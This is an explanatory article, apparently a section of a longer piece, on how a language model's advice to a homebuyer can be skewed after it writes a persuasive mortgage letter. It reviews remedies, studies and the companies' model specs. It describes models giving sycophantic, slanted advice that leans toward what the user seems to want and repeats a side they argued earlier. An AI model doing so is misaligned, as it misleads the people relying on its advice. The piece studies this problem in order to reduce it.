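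The buyer's third message asks for a neutral explanation, which marks a change of role more clearly than the request for advice did. Given the evidence from the swinging debate and the importance of the latest message, it should also move the model further from the advocate's role. Any remaining carryover would be harder to attribute to role-play and would suggest the influence of the letter's content or the model's own recommendation, both of which are still in the context.

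Truth probes don't detect omissions, which matters more for advice than for debates about consciousness. A letter arguing for a loan may correctly say that the payments will stay the same for five years but leave out the charge for repaying early. Every sentence in it would pass a perfect truth probe, and so would advice that left out the same fact. Steady probe readings after the model argues a side would therefore not show that its later advice was balanced.

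A more useful probe would detect which loan the model is leaning toward. Researchers could train one on conversations in which the buyer's circumstances clearly favour one loan, then apply it when the buyer asks for advice. The training data would have to include conversations in which the letter argues for one loan and the facts favour the other. Otherwise the probe might learn only which side the letter took, just as the probe trained on allies learned the answer the game required.

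## How can the advocate and the adviser be kept apart?

The surest way is to ask for advice in a new conversation that contains only the facts about the loans. Most other remedies leave the letter, or the request for it, in the text the model reads. But a new conversation takes more effort, and the homebuyer can easily leave out a fact that matters more to the advice than the bias would have.

Nobody seems to have compared the remedies on advice a model gives after being told to argue one side. Researchers have tested some of them on maths problems, error-finding and medical ethics, so their value to the buyer is partly inferred. The table lists them from the weakest separation to the strongest.

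| Remedy | Adviser reads the letter | Adviser reads the request for it | Cost to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to set the letter aside | yes | yes | one sentence |
| Label the letter as an assignment | yes | yes, with its purpose | one sentence |
| Ask for the opposing letter too | yes, and a second letter | yes | more to read |
| Ask for advice before the letter | no | no | planning ahead |
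| Remove the letter from the history | no | usually | software that allows it |
| Ask in a new conversation | no | no | writing out the facts |

### Leaving the letter in place

Telling the model to set the letter aside is easy but unreliable. A similar instruction probably weakened the effect of GPT-4o's Putin essays but did not remove it. To follow the instruction properly, a model would have to work out what it would have said if it had never written the letter, and nothing in the context records that. The model could also overcorrect. Gemma lost far too much confidence when another model contradicted it, so a model told "ignore that letter, it was one-sided" might take this as a hint that the fixed rate is wrong. It might then favor the variable rate, and the buyer could mistake that for balanced advice.

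A label explains why the letter was written. The buyer's request already partly explains this, so a label helps only if it adds something, such as "it's for my nephew's debating class". That removes a clue about what the buyer prefers, which should reduce sycophancy, but the letter stays in the context. Telling GPT-4o that its side had been chosen at random made little difference to its ratings of Putin. A story framed as fiction moved Gemma's truth signals less than role-play did, but that result may not apply to a letter about a real loan, which isn't fiction.

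A more demanding prompt asks the model to sort its material before it decides. In *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, Lee and Park (2026) had models divide each problem into facts, assumptions, and emotional or priority signals, then choose an action and give a reason. In the mortgage letter, "the payments stay the same for five years" would be a fact, "rates are bound to rise" an assumption, and "you'll sleep better" an emotional signal. An adviser that relied only on the facts would have ignored most of the advocacy.

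Lee and Park tested the prompt on 26 models, using Korean-language scenarios about decisions that students face. Repeated answers to the same problem became more alike in all 12 of the newer models. They also gave each model the sorted record of its first decision and asked again. The newer models changed their decision in 6.9 percent of matched trials, compared with 38.5 percent without the record.

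Lee and Park say this shows consistency, not better decisions. That consistency could even hurt the buyer, because the record included the model's earlier choice. If the letter had biased that choice, a more consistent model would be more likely to repeat the bias. One of the two researchers has applied for patents on parts of the method. For the buyer, the sorting step looks most useful for drawing up a list of facts for a separate adviser, with any earlier verdict left off.

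### Asking for the other side

The buyer could ask for an equally strong letter for the variable rate, but the two effects may not cancel. In the invented ratings used earlier to define carryover, the letter for the fixed rate raised the advice by 0.9 points and the letter against it lowered it by 0.6. If such effects simply add up, a model that had written both would still lean 0.3 points toward the fixed rate. GPT-4o's real ratings were more lopsided. A hostile essay written on request moved its rating of Xi Jinping much further than a favourable one did, so writing both might have left the rating about a point and a half too low.

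The order of the letters may matter too, since GPT-4o gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating evidence came last. A shorter version of the remedy asks the model to consider why the other side might be right. When Prasad and Nguyen gave debating models a prompt like this, the models' confidence of winning still rose, though by less than without the prompt. Neither test had the models give advice afterward.

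The opposing letter is still worth having, because it will probably mention the early repayment charge that the first letter left out. The buyer can also use the two letters to test for bias, by asking for the fixed-rate letter and then advice in one conversation, and for the variable-rate letter and then advice in another, with identical facts in both. Different recommendations would suggest that the letters are influencing the advice. Since a model's answers also vary by chance, the buyer would have to repeat each conversation a few times, which is a lot of work for one mortgage.

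### Asking for advice first

If the buyer asks "should I take it?" before ordering the letter, the letter cannot affect the answer, because a model's answer depends only on the text that comes before it. Researchers do not know how well this order protects the answers to the buyer's later questions, which come after both the recommendation and the letter.

Keeping the recommendation visible may make the model less likely to change it. Gemma never dropped an answer it could see unless another model contradicted it, and the models in Qian's debates kept their positions with their original answers still in the conversation. But the same tendency could make a model stick to a recommendation it made too early. Laban and colleagues found that coding and maths scores were much lower when models attempted a full answer near the start of a conversation than near the end. The buyer should therefore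 supply all the facts before asking, and start again if an important one turns up later.

Few people have the foresight to ask for advice first, but chat apps such as ChatGPT let a user edit an earlier message and continue from there in a new branch, without the messages that followed. The buyer can go back to the message that asked for the letter, keep the facts in it, and replace the request with "should I take it?" The model then gets the same input as if the buyer had asked for advice first.

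### Taking the letter out of the history

A developer can send the model a placeholder in place of the letter and leave the rest of the conversation unchanged. This method has been tested only by removing a model's ordinary replies, not arguments it was asked to write.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave three models 48 maths problems, one piece of information at a time. One version kept the model's earlier replies in the context, and the other kept only the user's messages. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by the last turn.

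| Model | With its earlier replies | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.8 | 89.6 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 85.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.3 | 35.4 |

The difference for Llama could be due to chance. Across all three models, 34 attempts succeeded only without the replies, and 5 succeeded only with them. Removing the replies also shortens the context, so Şenol does not attribute the whole gain to the absence of their content.

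*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on six kinds of task and found a much smaller benefit. Replacing every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" raised the final score by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller sample, repeating the placeholder until it was as long as the original reply raised the score by 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short version, so the gain did not come from shortening the replies.

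The researchers then took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received all the instructions at once, and replaced one reply at a time. More than half of the replacements (57.6 percent) changed nothing, but 63.7 percent of the conversations contained at least one reply whose replacement improved the result. Some improvements may be luck, because the researchers chose conversations that had gone badly. Still, the results suggest removing only the letter and keeping harmless replies, such as one explaining how an early repayment charge works.

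Later messages can depend on what a developer removes. Huang and colleagues shortened the histories of real conversations in several ways and had GPT-5 judge the resulting answers. Removing all the model's replies but keeping the user's messages reduced quality slightly, while removing the entire history reduced it a lot. Summarising each reply in one sentence often worked better than keeping the full text.

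In the buyer's conversation, such a summary might be "The assistant wrote a letter arguing for the fixed rate." The model could then understand a later remark about "the letter" without rereading the full text. But the summary would still record a position in the model's own turn, and some models give weight to that. Huang and colleagues saw a sign of this when they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated filler. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier "unrelated garbage text", which it had not written.

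Removing the letter also leaves the buyer's request in place, which hints at what the buyer wants. The earlier formula for the lean adds a context effect, self-commitment and sycophancy. With the invented value of 0.3 for each, the lean is 0.9 for a buyer who prefers the fixed rate. Removing the letter eliminates the first two effects and leaves 0.3. If the system preserves the model's private reasoning between turns, the developer also has to delete the planning behind the letter.

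### The mortgage conversation, worked twice

Suppose the buyer needs £200,000. The fixed rate is 5.0 percent for five years, with a charge of 3 percent of the loan for repaying early. The variable rate is now 4.6 percent, with no such charge. The buyer expects to move in about two years and would then have to repay the loan. In the first message, the buyer gives all these details and asks for a persuasive letter to the spouse. The model writes a letter that focuses on steady payments and leaves out the move and the charge.

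The buyer can now ask for advice in the same conversation, or open a new one and paste in a note.

| | Adviser in the same conversation | Adviser in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Rates and charge | in the first message | in the note |
| Move in two years | in the first message | only if the note mentions it |
| Request for a persuasive letter | yes | no |
| The letter | yes, a page on steady payments | no |
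| Question | "Should I take it?" | "Which loan suits us better, and what would change your answer?" |

Treating the loan as interest-only to keep the sums simple, two years at the fixed rate cost £20,000 in interest plus a £6,000 charge on moving, or £26,000. Two years at 4.6 percent cost £18,400. The variable rate would have to average 6.5 percent over the two years before the fixed rate became cheaper:

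26,000 ÷ (2 × 200,000) = 0.065

Both advisers should therefore favour the variable rate, unless the buyer expects a sharp rise or couldn't afford one. The adviser in the same conversation has every fact it needs, but it also has a page of text that treats steady payments as all that matters. It might recommend the fixed rate and mention the charge only in passing, or recommend the variable rate more weakly than the figures justify.

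If the buyer's note leaves out the move, the fixed rate would cost £50,000 in interest over five years, with no charge. The variable rate would cost as much if it averaged only 5.0 percent, which would take a rise of less than half a point. An unbiased adviser could therefore reasonably recommend the fixed rate, and the buyer would get a worse answer from the new conversation than from the old one. The move is easy to leave out because the buyer has just read a letter that doesn't mention it.

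If the model that wrote the letter also writes the note summarising the facts for the new conversation, the note may repeat the letter's omissions and so bias the advice there. Copying the loan terms from the lender's documents avoids this, as does reusing the first message without the request for the letter. Asking what would change the recommendation can prompt the adviser to bring up a possible move that the buyer forgot to mention.

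Şenol's second study suggests how much a good note can help. Three models answered questions over 100 turns about quantities that kept changing, such as how many crates a warehouse held. With the full conversation in context, accuracy fell from about 60 percent to 10 percent within twenty turns. When the models instead received a summary of the current state and the new message, accuracy was 52 to 59 points higher. A program had calculated that summary exactly, so Şenol treats the result as an upper limit for what ordinary summaries could achieve. The models' answers stayed fairly coherent and consistent as their accuracy fell, so smooth, confident advice doesn't show that the context is harmless.

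### One session against separate sessions

A new conversation with the same facts is the control condition, so its carryover is zero by definition. How much the advice to the buyer improves depends on how much the letter had distorted it.

The most direct comparison of asking questions in one conversation with asking them separately comes from medical ethics. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, which of two patients should receive a scarce treatment when one had harmed their own health, for example by smoking or drinking. In the main experiment, each model answered questions about many such cases in one conversation. As a check, the researchers asked every question again in a separate prompt that contained only the case.

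Scores in the long conversation differed from those in separate prompts by an average of 0.44 points on a five-point scale in one set of cases and 0.56 points on a seven-point scale in the other. Models chose to allocate the treatment at random 83 percent of the time in the long conversation and 64 percent of the time in separate prompts. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the accumulated conversation reinforced the tendency to randomise, which would fit a model repeating its earlier choices.

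However, the scores did not move consistently in one direction. On the seven-point questions, the rises and falls almost cancelled out, for an average change of −0.04, and the main findings held in both formats. Nobody had asked these models to argue for anything, so the long conversation had no assigned side to favour. If the buyer gets a different answer in a new conversation, that does not prove the letter biased the earlier answer, because other text in the earlier conversation could have changed it.

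The research on reviewing work is less encouraging. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) had models check 30 pieces of work containing 150 known errors, either in the session that produced the work or in a fresh one. The fresh sessions did better. But *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) re-analysed the data without one run of uncertain origin and found a gap small enough to be due to chance. The fresh sessions scored 28.6 percent and the original sessions 27.1 percent on F1, which combines how many errors a reviewer finds with how many of its reports are correct.

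A second review in the same session did not seem to help. Its precision, the share of reported errors that were real, was 21.0 percent, versus 26.2 percent for a single review. A reviewer in a separate session that could also see the original request scored 23.8 percent on F1, lower than both of the others. The researchers did not test that difference, and the reviews also differed in language, so it is only a weak reason to keep the request for the letter out of the buyer's note.

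Finding errors is very different from recommending a loan, and these models had no side to defend when they produced the work. There should be more for a fresh session to correct in a commissioned letter. Still, the small gap suggests that separating the sessions may help less than expected, especially if the model's main weakness is present in every session.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

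The companies' published norms allow the letter and call for honest advice afterward, but their main provisions don't directly address carryover from one to the other. Anthropic treats persuasive writing on request as a performative assertion and a later answer to "should I take it?" as a sincere one. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, gives playing devil's advocate as an example of a performative assertion.

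This distinction sets a standard for each reply but doesn't explain how a model should move from arguing a side to giving advice. The advice could be slanted and still sincere, in the sense that it is the model's best answer given everything in its context, including the letter. Anthropic's norm against creating false impressions through selective emphasis applies to such advice, but it doesn't help the model notice that the letter has already influenced which points it emphasizes.

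In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its guidelines around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and honesty (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Writing the letter as ordered would fall under faithfulness to human intent, while the advice has to satisfy both. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection called "consider context carefully" explains how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want.

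Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises the guidance as using a person's history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. He also quotes a warning against treating a predicted decision as one the user has already made. A model that followed both would not assume that a user who asked for a letter supporting the fixed rate had decided to choose it. This guidance is relevant to sycophancy, but it concerns what the context reveals about the user, whereas self-commitment and context effects come from the model's own letter.

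Models also don't always follow the norms written for them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier edition of these guidelines, acknowledged that the company's released models did not yet fully reflect it.

### What a new conversation still brings with it

A fresh adviser has the same trained parameters as the advocate, so it has the same default leanings. GPT-4o's control ratings of Putin were the model's own starting point, not a neutral assessment. If a model tends to favour the safer-sounding loan, it will have that tendency in every new conversation. Asking three times would show the buyer how much the answers vary by chance, but not whether they share a bias. Another company's model or a human mortgage adviser may lean differently, and the human can also ask for facts the buyer forgot to mention.

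Some chat apps can undo this separation by saving notes about a user and adding them to later conversations. A note such as "is trying to persuade spouse to take a fixed rate" would show the new adviser what the buyer seems to want, even if none of the letter is in its context. The buyer wouldn't see the note in the conversation.

Lehr and colleagues switched off ChatGPT's memory for their main studies to prevent this. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) put each legal scenario in its own chat and used ChatGPT's Temporary Chat mode, so that earlier runs could not influence later ones. The buyer can do the same, but a temporary chat also lacks useful details the app may have saved, such as the buyer's irregular income, so these have to go into the note as well.
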